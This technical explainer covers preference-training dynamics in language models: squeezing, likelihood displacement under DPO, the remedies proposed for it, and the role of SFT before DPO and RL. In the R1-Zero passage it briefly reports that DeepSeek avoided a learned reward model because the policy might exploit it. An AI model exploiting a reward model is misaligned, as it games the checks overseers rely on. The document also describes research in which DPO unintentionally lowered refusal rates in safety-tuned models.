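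The positive or negative part can be useful even when it works against the final answers. When Wang and colleagues removed the negative part early in training, or the positive part late, the trained model won fewer comparisons. They suggest that while one part sets the direction, the other restrains it. If so, rejected answers may matter most for how well what a model learns from DPO carries over to unfamiliar prompts, which a test on familiar prompts wouldn't measure.

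PPO and GRPO showed a steadier pattern. The positive part of the update always moved the model towards its final answers, and the negative part offset most or all of that movement. Wang and colleagues think the negative part keeps the model trying alternatives, which agrees with the higher entropy that Zhu and colleagues found in models trained on wrong solutions. The evidence for this is indirect. Pushing a model away from one answer doesn't necessarily lead it to a better one, and in PPO the combined update pointed slightly away from the final answers, which is odd because training ended at those answers.

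The researchers also changed the balance between the positive and negative parts during training. Their version of DPO began with only the positive part and gradually moved to only the negative part. For PPO and GRPO, they left the positive part unchanged and weakened or strengthened the negative part on a schedule. These versions scored higher than the standard ones on preference, mathematics and tool-use tests, averaged over three runs. They also have more settings to tune, which may account for some of the gain. No single schedule suited all three methods, so a developer can't simply reuse one method's best weight for negative examples in another.

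## When does pushing an answer down make the model worse?

Lowering the probability of one answer raises the total probability of the others, but a purely negative signal doesn't specify which ones should gain. Zhu and colleagues' models improved when training only penalised their own wrong solutions. Under other conditions, penalising an answer can make a good answer less likely, or move probability to an answer worse than the rejected one.

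### Squeezing probability into the favourite

Suppose a model gives a good answer with probability 0.15, a wrong answer with probability 0.80 and another bad answer with probability 0.05. A labeller rejects only the last one, and training takes a gradient step of size one to lower its log-probability. The logits change by the same rule as in the earlier teddy bear example.

| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After |
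|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.09 |
| Wrong but dominant | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.90 |
| Rejected | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 |

The good answer loses about two-fifths of its probability, although nobody judged it bad. Its logit rises, but the dominant wrong answer's logit rises much more.

For a small step of this kind, an answer $i$ that nobody rejected gains probability only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_{\text{rejected}}$$

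In this example the threshold is about 0.62, so only the dominant answer is above it and gains probability. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold was 0.18, so both remaining answers gained. The threshold is high when the model puts most of its probability on one answer and the rejected answer was already unlikely.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that a training step penalising one option of a simple classifier always lowers that option's probability and raises that of the most likely of the others. They then simulated a classifier with 50 options. When all the options were about equally likely, the penalised option's lost probability spread evenly over the rest. When a few options were much more likely than the rest and the researchers penalised the top one, the other likely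 options gained. When they instead penalised an option with a probability of about 0.00001, the top option gained and all the others fell sharply, including the other likely ones.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the same pattern in Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from public datasets. The answers came from other sources, so both answers in a pair often had low probability under the models. During training, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both all became less likely. To see where the probability went, they added up the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen answer. This sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. By comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves from −130 to −90.

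A model's most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on these tokens is one reason why models repeat phrases after preference training. In models that handle images as well as text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* also traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives a low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but DPO often still gives the pair enough weight to keep pushing the rejected answer down.

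The proof covers a negative step on its own, but DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. If the good answer in the table were the chosen one, a full step on the pair would raise its probability from 0.15 to 0.33. As long as every answer has its own logit, a step on a pair never lowers the chosen answer's probability. Ren and Sutherland agree that the upward push cancels the squeezing when both pushes act on the same context. They expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts differ, as they do once two answers have diverged.

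### A loss that falls while both answers do

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10, the gap in scores is 2 and the loss is 0.13. If the chosen answer's log-probability instead falls by 10 and the rejected answer's by 30, the loss is also 0.13, but the chosen answer is 22,000 times less likely than before.

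Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They point out that after SFT both answers are far more likely than meaningless text, so ordinary forgetting tends to lower both. Once the gap between the two answers is wide enough, DPO does almost nothing to raise them again.

This explains why the chosen answer's probability can fall under this loss, but not why it falls so often. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the fall likelihood displacement and studied it in a very simple case. They gave three models statements to agree or disagree with in a single token, fine-tuned the models on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table shows averages over ten prompts.

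| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability, before and at its lowest | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
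| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability moved to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

The cause is how a model computes its logits. Every token has a vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which cancels whatever the two vectors have in common.

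Suppose DPO is used to train a model to prefer "No" to "Never". In an invented two-dimensional example, the vector for "No" is $(-1, 1)$, "Never" is $(-2, 1)$ and "Yes" is $(1, 0)$. The first number roughly represents agreement. "No" minus "Never" is $(1, 0)$, which points towards agreement. A step of size one in this direction changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and +1. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which is the goal of the training. But if the model began with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, two such steps lower "No" to 0.25 and raise "Yes" to 0.75.

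For longer answers, the theory in *Unintentional Unalignment* adds a dependence on the model's internal states as it reads the two answers. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these states over the chosen and the rejected answer, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, so the theory predicts that the chosen answer will lose probability. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs grouped by score. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen answers became more likely.

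### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two already fairly safe models refuse more harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model identified refusals, which always ranked above compliance. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It also fell on new prompts.

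The models already refused most of the prompts, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. The two were similar, like "No" and "Never", and making one less likely also made other refusals less likely. Training only on pairs with two harmful answers caused a similar drop in refusals. Another set of pairs, with answers from many different models and labels from people, caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals.

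This test was deliberately narrow, because the training data contained only unsafe prompts. But a developer could easily make the same mistake, since sampling two answers from a mostly safe model and ranking them is a natural way to try to make it safer. The loss would keep falling even as the model got worse.

### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

In mathematics and tool use, the chosen and rejected answers can be nearly identical, since a single digit or setting can make an answer wrong. In 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed that a small edit distance between the two answers, meaning few changes turn one into the other, causes the probability of the chosen answer to fall.

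Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, found this problem in tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. They had a model insert specific errors, such as a missing parameter, into correct calls, so most of the text in each pair was identical. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the correct and the wrong calls fell, and the gradient shrank towards zero.

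Their analysis, which builds on Pal and colleagues', shows how this can happen. Suppose the chosen answer has "3 + 5 = 8" where the rejected one has "3 + 5 = 7", and the two are otherwise identical. DPO pushes each token's logit up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one. Before the digit, the contexts are the same, so the two pushes cancel. After it, the pushes can differ in size, because each is proportional to one minus the token's probability. If the next token has a probability of 0.9 after the correct digit and 0.6 after the wrong one, the downward push is four times as large as the upward push. The model represents the two contexts almost identically, so both pushes act on nearly the same logit, and the token becomes less likely in both answers. Over a long continuation, these losses can outweigh the gain at the digit.

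DPO's weight on each pair also does little to slow the push. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *As Simple as Fine-tuning* in which the model assigns 0.8 to the correct digit and 0.05 to the wrong one. If the reference model found the two equally likely, the gap in log-probability is about 2.8. At $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the pair's weight only from 0.5 to 0.43, so DPO keeps pushing although the model has clearly learned the difference. A larger $\beta$ would slow the push sooner, but pairs that differ more would then receive too little training.

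Razin and colleagues found that CHES predicted displacement in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, but edit distance did not. Edit distance might still predict it for tool calls or arithmetic. The two datasets consist of general requests, for which two answers, such as two refusals, can share few words and still have similar representations in the model.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, which penalizes the model if that answer becomes less likely. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals. But the extra term also trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, and Guo and colleagues warn that it may interfere with the purpose of preference training.

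Mao and colleagues' comparison suggests how large this drawback can be. It includes CPO, which they describe as DPO with an SFT term. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a fixed GPT-4 baseline on difficult user requests, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B: GSM8K | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B: GSM8K |
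|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.1 | 78.5 | 18.9 | 42.7 |
| DPO | 62.2 | 70.5 | 30.4 | 42.2 |
| CPO | 44.9 | 79.2 | 28.3 | 42.3 |
| SimPO | 52.5 | 56.6 | 36.6 | 33.7 |
| BNF | 52.1 | 77.0 | 34.5 | 39.7 |

On the Llama model, CPO avoided DPO's 8-point loss in mathematics but achieved only about a third of DPO's gain on Arena-Hard. On the Mistral model, DPO barely harmed mathematics, so CPO's SFT term had little loss to prevent.

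BNF, short for bidirectional negative feedback, is Mao and colleagues' own method, and it limits the downward push itself. Without a limit, the push grows as the rejected token becomes rarer. Under BNF, once the token's probability $\pi_\theta$ is below the reference model's $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the push is

$$\pi_\theta \cdot \frac{1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

apart from a division by the length of the answer. If the reference probability is 0.05, the push starts at 0.95, as it does without the bound. By the time the probability has fallen to 0.01, the push is only 0.19 and not 0.99.

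In the three-answer example at the start of this section, a first step under BNF would still reduce the probability of the good answer from 0.15 to 0.09. A second step would reduce it to about 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the bound. The bound limits how much squeezing accumulates, but it doesn't redirect probability to the good answer.

BNF's results are mixed. With the Llama model, it lost 1.5 points on GSM8K, far fewer than DPO, but with the Mistral model it lost 3 points while DPO lost only half a point. With Gemma-2-9B, the two methods were nearly equal on both tests, and neither reduced mathematical performance. BNF's practical advantages are that it needs no $\beta$ and can learn from single answers labelled good or bad. Mao and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

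Other losses also score each answer separately. *ASFT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces DPO's comparison with separate terms for the two answers, and its term for the rejected one has the same form as the 2019 unlikelihood penalty. Cui and colleagues switched to KTO, which compares each answer with a fixed reference point rather than with the other answer in its pair. Their argument that KTO raises the probability of the correct tokens holds only if the correct answers receive more weight than the wrong ones.

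Guo and colleagues instead add the missing information to DPO. Their method, PRO, treats all unlabelled answers as one additional answer, whose probability is whatever the labelled ones leave over. Comparing the labelled answers with this remainder determines their overall probability as well as the gap between them. PRO adds almost no computation, but it controls only the total probability of the unlabelled answers, so a bad one can still become more likely as others become less likely.

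Developers can also remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and models trained on them refused more often than models trained with an added SFT term. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is expensive if people labelled it. Filtering may also remove near-misses, which earlier experiments found to be the most useful negative examples. Both findings can hold if the useful near-misses differ clearly from the preferred answers in the model's internal states, as harmful answers differ from refusals, but nobody has shown that this is true when the only difference is a single wrong digit.

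Sampling fresh pairs from the model addresses the squeezing effect more directly. A model that gives the dominant wrong answer 80% of the time will usually produce that answer when sampled, so the penalty falls on it. One step against it would raise the good answer's probability from 15% to 20%. Ren and Sutherland support this remedy with their simulated classifier, but they didn't measure it in language models. Guo and colleagues estimate that sampling is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training, and someone also has to label the new answers. Sampling isn't a complete remedy, because the two answers in a pair can still be too similar, as they were in most of the pairs that models wrote for the refusal experiment.

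Ren and Sutherland tested an alternative, running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so DPO no longer pushes down answers the model hardly ever gives. They compared the resulting 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model with one that had ordinary SFT on the chosen answers.

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
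|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

As expected, the model was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, though the judges disagreed considerably about how much better. The method needs only some extra SFT, but it relies on DPO to undo what the model has learned from the rejected answers. That risk is reasonable if those answers are just second best, but not if they contain insecure code or dangerous instructions.

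### When the fall is harmless

A labeller prefers the chosen answer to only one other answer, so sometimes the chosen answer should become less likely. Suppose the reference model finds three answers equally likely and their true scores are 3, 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the labelled pair contains the second and third answers, the probability of the chosen one should fall from 0.33 to 0.11, because the first answer, which the labeller never saw, is better.

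A fall in the preferred answer's probability can also be harmless when the probability moves to paraphrases. A story about a dog and a grasshopper has many good versions, so it hardly matters if the one in the dataset becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign and the harmful kind catastrophic. They suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. A fall is more worrying for a refusal, a tool call or a calculation, because most of the alternatives are wrong.

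Neither the training loss nor the gap between the scores distinguishes these cases, so a developer should record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately. If the chosen answers' log-probabilities fall, those of a few paraphrases help to show why. If the paraphrases' log-probabilities hold steady or rise, that suggests the model has changed its wording. If they fall too, as they did in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the model may also have become less likely to express the same meaning.

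A rise in the summed log-probability of the model's most likely tokens is a useful warning of squeezing, particularly if the log-probabilities of all other tokens fall. It doesn't prove harm, because the sum would also rise in a model that became rightly confident about arithmetic. For GRPO, where the answers change in every round, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* proposes a score that identifies potentially harmful tokens before each update.

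All of these measurements cover only texts that the developer chose in advance, so they can miss probability that has moved to other texts. The most direct way to detect such a shift is to sample new answers regularly and check them. In the refusal experiment, counting refusals on a few hundred prompts during training would have exposed the problem while the loss still looked normal.

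## Must supervised fine-tuning come first?

Several remedies for likelihood displacement add SFT back into preference training, either as a term in the loss or as another pass over the answers. This raises the question of whether SFT needs its own stage, and whether it has to come before the comparisons. Researchers have tried leaving it out, merging it with preference training and using the demonstrations in other ways. The results depend heavily on what the base model can already do.

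### What SFT prepares

A base model continues text, and on the web a question is often followed by more questions or an advertisement instead of an answer. SFT teaches the model to reply and then stop. Until it does that fairly reliably, people have few proper answers to compare, and a program that checks answers may find none.

SFT also supplies the reference model. The best policy reweights this model's probabilities by score. At $\beta = 0.1$, if good replies score one point above everything else, their odds are multiplied by about 22,000. If the reference is a base model that gives a good reply once in a million attempts, the best policy gives one only 2% of the time. If SFT has already raised that rate to 1%, the best policy gives one 99.6% of the time.

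DPO can use a reference model other than the SFT model. In *Pre-DPO* (2025), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached a length-adjusted win rate of 10.5% after one pass of ordinary DPO and 11.0% after two. A new run that used the one-pass DPO model as its reference, but still started training from the SFT model, reached 12.5%.

The remaining reason applies when the model writes both answers in a pair. If a share $p$ of its answers to a prompt is good, two random answers include exactly one good one with probability

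$$2p(1-p)$$

because the good answer can come first or second. At $p = 0.01$ the probability is 2%, so a developer who wants 1,000 such pairs has to collect about 50,000. At $p = 0.3$ it is 42%, and about 2,400 pairs are enough.

GRPO learns from a group of $k$ answers only if their rewards differ, which is more likely in larger groups. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, and each is right with probability $p$, the chance that the rewards differ is $1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$. With eight answers, this is 8% at $p = 0.01$ and 94% at $p = 0.3$.

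The pair formula is symmetrical, so only 2% of pairs are mixed at $p = 0.99$, the same as at $p = 0.01$. This was part of the problem in the refusal experiment, where most pairs contained two refusals. The average of $p$ over many prompts can also mislead. A model that always succeeds on 30% of prompts and always fails on the rest has an average of 0.3 but never produces a mixed pair. SFT therefore prepares a model best when it makes good answers possible on many prompts without making them certain.

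Labellers can rank two poor answers, and the model still learns something from the ranking. Developers can also avoid the shortage of good answers by taking answers from other models, though the model then learns from mistakes it might not make itself.

### DPO on a base model

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tested DPO without SFT in *Zephyr*, using other models' answers. They started from Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. Their demonstrations were about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. The comparison pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

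GPT-4 also judged the results. On MT-Bench it gives each reply in a two-turn conversation a score out of ten, and on AlpacaEval it compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

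DPO did very badly without SFT. Other models had supplied good answers for training, so a lack of them can't be the reason. Tunstall and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn from feedback at all without SFT, but their own example suggests a narrower problem. When asked a riddle about overtaking a runner in a race, the model trained only with DPO gave the correct answer. It then kept printing the markers that open each speaker's turn, with nothing between them, because DPO had not taught it where a reply ends.

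In the other rows, training on the chosen answers as demonstrations lowered both scores, while DPO, which also uses the rejected answers, raised the MT-Bench score. DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, but these runs used a single pass of DPO. The released Zephyr model had three passes and scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 is also a flawed judge because, as Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge, it tends to favour long answers and models trained on its own output.

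More recent results also suggest that SFT matters. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) tested language models that make recommendations. On both datasets, preference training without SFT gave worse results than no fine-tuning at all. SFT alone also did considerably worse than the two stages together.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) offers an explanation based on work with models that handle images. The preference pairs came from a different family of models than the one being trained, and one run had a turning point partway through training. The researchers suggest that the model had to adjust to differences in format before it could learn from the preferences. They also tried SFT on the chosen answers before DPO to bring the model closer to the data, much as Rafailov and colleagues advised.

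### Card games and street directions

Reinforcement learning can fail without SFT for similar reasons. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on a card game in which it had to combine four numbers to make 24. When they applied PPO directly to the base model, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling replies, and the checker couldn't find an equation in them to reward.

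A round of SFT fixed this. The researchers then gave the resulting model either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of compute, and tested it under rules it hadn't trained on. In the card game, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, navigating a city, the model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Both tasks had one version in text and one with images.

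| Task under new rules | After the first SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are shares of games solved, and the navigation figures are shares of correct steps. More SFT made the model worse under the new rules every time. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means the model kept giving compass directions whatever the instructions said, since every demonstration had used them. Demonstrations that covered both rules might have prevented this. But reinforcement learning also trained the model on only one rule, and it improved performance under the other.

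Part of that improvement came from letting the model revise its answers after the checker commented on them. In the text card game, reinforcement learning raised performance under the new rules by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round. Ordinary SFT has no equivalent to these comments, so the two methods differed in feedback as well as in loss function.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that developers can narrow the gap by filtering the demonstrations. It also cites earlier work in which fairly small models learned to reason better from a stronger model's solutions than from reinforcement learning. This makes sense if a small model rarely finds a correct solution on its own.

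Chu and colleagues claim that SFT is necessary for base models that don't follow instructions. They had to limit the claim to those models because DeepSeek had just reported a base model that did well without SFT.

### Reinforcement learning from the start

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero from its large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only reinforcement learning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retells the company's report, DeepSeek's earlier work had relied heavily on demonstrations that took a long time to collect, and the company wanted to find out whether a model could learn to reason without demonstrations.

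DeepSeek trained the model using GRPO, with rewards that a program could compute. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The program checked final answers in mathematics against known ones and ran the code the model wrote. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because the policy might have found ways to exploit it over such a long run, which lasted 10,400 steps according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

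Other parts of the setup did what SFT usually does. The model learned how to lay out an answer from a fixed prompt template and the format reward. The base model served as the reference, but it hardly restrained the policy because the KL coefficient was only 0.001. By the formula for the best policy, a reward one point higher would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{1000}$. The base model must already have solved some of the problems, since GRPO can't learn from groups in which every answer fails.

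During training, R1-Zero began to check its work, reconsider steps and try other approaches, although nobody had given it demonstrations of this. This behavior may have come from pretraining text, which contains many examples of people doing the same.

R1-Zero shows that a capable base model can skip supervised fine-tuning when a program can judge its answers, but it doesn't show that people could usefully compare a base model's replies to open-ended requests. A program can reward a correct number at the end of an almost unreadable page, while a person making an open-ended request needs a reply they can read.

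R1-Zero's answers were in fact hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the model it released for general use, DeepSeek therefore put demonstrations first after all. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes four stages:

| Stage | Data or reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Thousands of long worked solutions | Prevent instability early in reinforcement learning |
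| Reinforcement learning | Automatic checks, plus a reward for using one language | Improve reasoning |
| SFT | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | Add writing, role-play and other general skills |
| Reinforcement learning | Human preferences as well as reasoning | Make the model more helpful and less harmful |

DeepSeek also reported better performance than R1-Zero's when training began with demonstrations designed around human ideas of good reasoning. This first SFT stage was small. Most of R1's SFT came after reinforcement learning, once the model could write good demonstrations, and the reasoning examples in that later stage were the model's own correct solutions.

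### One stage for both

ORPO can train a base model in a single stage because it adds a penalty for the rejected answer to the SFT loss. It still uses demonstrations, since each chosen answer serves as one.

In fact, ORPO is almost entirely SFT at the beginning. Suppose the typical token probability is 0.3 in both answers and the penalty has a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$. From the gradient that Hong and colleagues derive, the penalty pushes the rejected answer down with a strength of

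$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{1-0.3} \approx 0.07$$

and pushes the chosen answer up by the same amount. The SFT term adds a push of 1 on the chosen answer, for a total of 1.07. The model therefore learns the format mostly from the SFT term while the penalty keeps the rejected answer from rising along with the chosen one.

The factor $1/(1-P)$ rises with an answer's probability, from 1.1 at $P = 0.1$ to 10 at $P = 0.9$. This contradicts Hong and colleagues' claim that the factor speeds up learning when the probability is low. The SFT term is a simpler explanation for ORPO's quick progress from a base model.

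Researchers trained three base models on UltraFeedback and compared them with models trained in two stages. The newer version of AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with GPT-4's, so its win rates are much lower than the older version's.

| Model and training | Original AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
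| Llama 2 7B, Meta's chat version | 71.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Zephyr | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.2% |

ORPO clearly beat two-stage training on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but a weak baseline may explain part of the gap. When Hong and colleagues gave Llama 2 one pass of SFT and three of DPO, its answers were too poor to evaluate, even though Zephyr had done well with a similar recipe that used a separate set of conversations for SFT. On Mistral, ORPO's lead over Zephyr was about as large as the standard error. One-stage training can therefore match two-stage training, at least for models of this size, and it saves the developer a training run.

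### Demonstrations in new roles

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) doesn't need anyone to compare answers, because it always labels the demonstration as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. After each round of training, the improved model writes new rejected answers for the next round.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) started from the SFT version of Zephyr and used 50,000 of the model's own answers. After one round, the model did about as well on a set of standard tests as one trained with DPO on 62,000 new preference pairs, and after two rounds it did better on most of them. SPIN got more out of existing demonstrations, but it isn't a way to skip SFT because it started with a model that had already been through it.

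SPIN's labels also become less reliable as the model improves, and many would be wrong once the model often writes as well as its demonstrators, as Llama 2's SFT model did. At best, SPIN trains the model to match the demonstrations, whereas people or a reward model could rate its responses above them.

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, turn each demonstration into a source of rewards. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a separate network converts each answer and the demonstration into vectors that represent their meaning. The reward for an answer is the cosine similarity between its vector and the demonstration's:

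$$r = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y) \rVert \, \lVert E(y^*) \rVert}$$

where $y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the demonstration and $E$ is the network. The reward is highest when the vectors point in the same direction, which two answers can achieve with quite different wording. Reinforcement learning then favours the answers closest in meaning to the demonstration. Unlike SFT, this gives the model a negative signal about its own weaker answers without asking people for any new judgements.

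The researchers trained three base models on 100,000 demonstrations from the Tülu collection. They compared SFT alone, RLSR alone and the two in sequence. The table shows results for the larger of the two networks used to compute rewards. IFEval tests whether models follow explicit instructions, and the AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for length.

| Model and test | Base | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
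|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 18.0 | 58.4 | 13.7 | 65.8 |
| Llama 8B, AlpacaEval | 0.2 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 42.0 | 56.7 | 55.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen 7B, AlpacaEval | 9.0 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 17.5 |
| Qwen 32B, IFEval | 49.2 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 32B, AlpacaEval | 6.0 | 14.1 | 20.1 | 20.5 |

RLSR outperformed SFT on AlpacaEval here but not on IFEval, although the paper's title says that it outperforms SFT in instruction following. For the Llama model, RLSR lowered the IFEval score, while SFT more than tripled it. One likely reason is that similarity in meaning doesn't measure whether an answer has, for example, exactly three bullet points. The Qwen models already followed many instructions before training, so they had less to learn from SFT.

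RLSR taught the Llama model to end its answers. Before RLSR, the base model's answers on AlpacaEval were about 24 times as long as afterward. So reinforcement learning can teach some parts of the format without training the model to imitate demonstrations directly, although the reward still came from demonstrations.

SFT followed by RLSR was best in every row, but it used more computing than either method alone, and the experiment has no control in which SFT runs for longer. Starting with SFT also hurt performance on tests of knowledge. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 65.4 to 57.0 after SFT, and RLSR afterwards raised it only to 57.7. With RLSR alone, the score was 65.5. Skipping SFT would therefore suit a developer who cares mostly about keeping the base model's knowledge, provided the model can already follow instructions.

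With a different set of demonstrations, Infinity, SFT beat RLSR for the Llama model on AlpacaEval as well, by 14.9% to 10.8%. Training with both methods in sequence reached 30.5%.

### How much SFT is too much?

Doing SFT first is usually best, but training until the SFT model scores as high as possible can leave less for the next stage to improve. Tunstall and colleagues got their best model from one pass of SFT and three of DPO. When they used more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse.

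Chu and colleagues found a more extreme case when they applied reinforcement learning to a model that had trained far too long on demonstrations for one set of card rules. Reinforcement learning couldn't restore the model's performance under new rules, because the model kept applying the old ones and reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model still gives.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, examined this on a larger scale. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with GRPO, and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. They cite conflicting views from DeepSeek, which considered initial SFT necessary, and Meta, which warned in its Llama 4 report that too much SFT could constrain later reinforcement learning.

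Their results support Meta's warning. Eight passes through the same demonstrations gave a higher score after SFT than two passes, but a clearly lower score after reinforcement learning. A Mistral model kept improving during SFT for up to four passes, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. For a Qwen base model, SFT raised the score substantially at first, but the score after reinforcement learning was lower than it was without SFT.

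Supervised fine-tuning on the shortest solutions raised scores fastest, perhaps because those solutions resembled what the model already wrote. But after reinforcement learning, models fine-tuned on solutions of varied length did better than those fine-tuned on the shortest ones.

Repeating demonstrations can still help. With the same amount of computing, two passes through half of the demonstrations usually work better than one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

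The pair calculation helps to explain how a high SFT score can be misleading. One model might always solve half of the problems and never solve the others. A second model might solve 80% of the problems in 40% of its attempts at each and never solve the rest, so its average score is 32%. If GRPO samples eight answers per problem, none of the first model's groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, but about 79% of the second model's do. The second model therefore has much more to gain from GRPO, despite its lower score.

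Kang and colleagues therefore suggest measuring success over 64 attempts, or pass@64. They used rank correlation to compare how well this and the ordinary score predicted the models' ranking after reinforcement learning. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

| What varied during SFT | Model | Ordinary score | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
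| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Which examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
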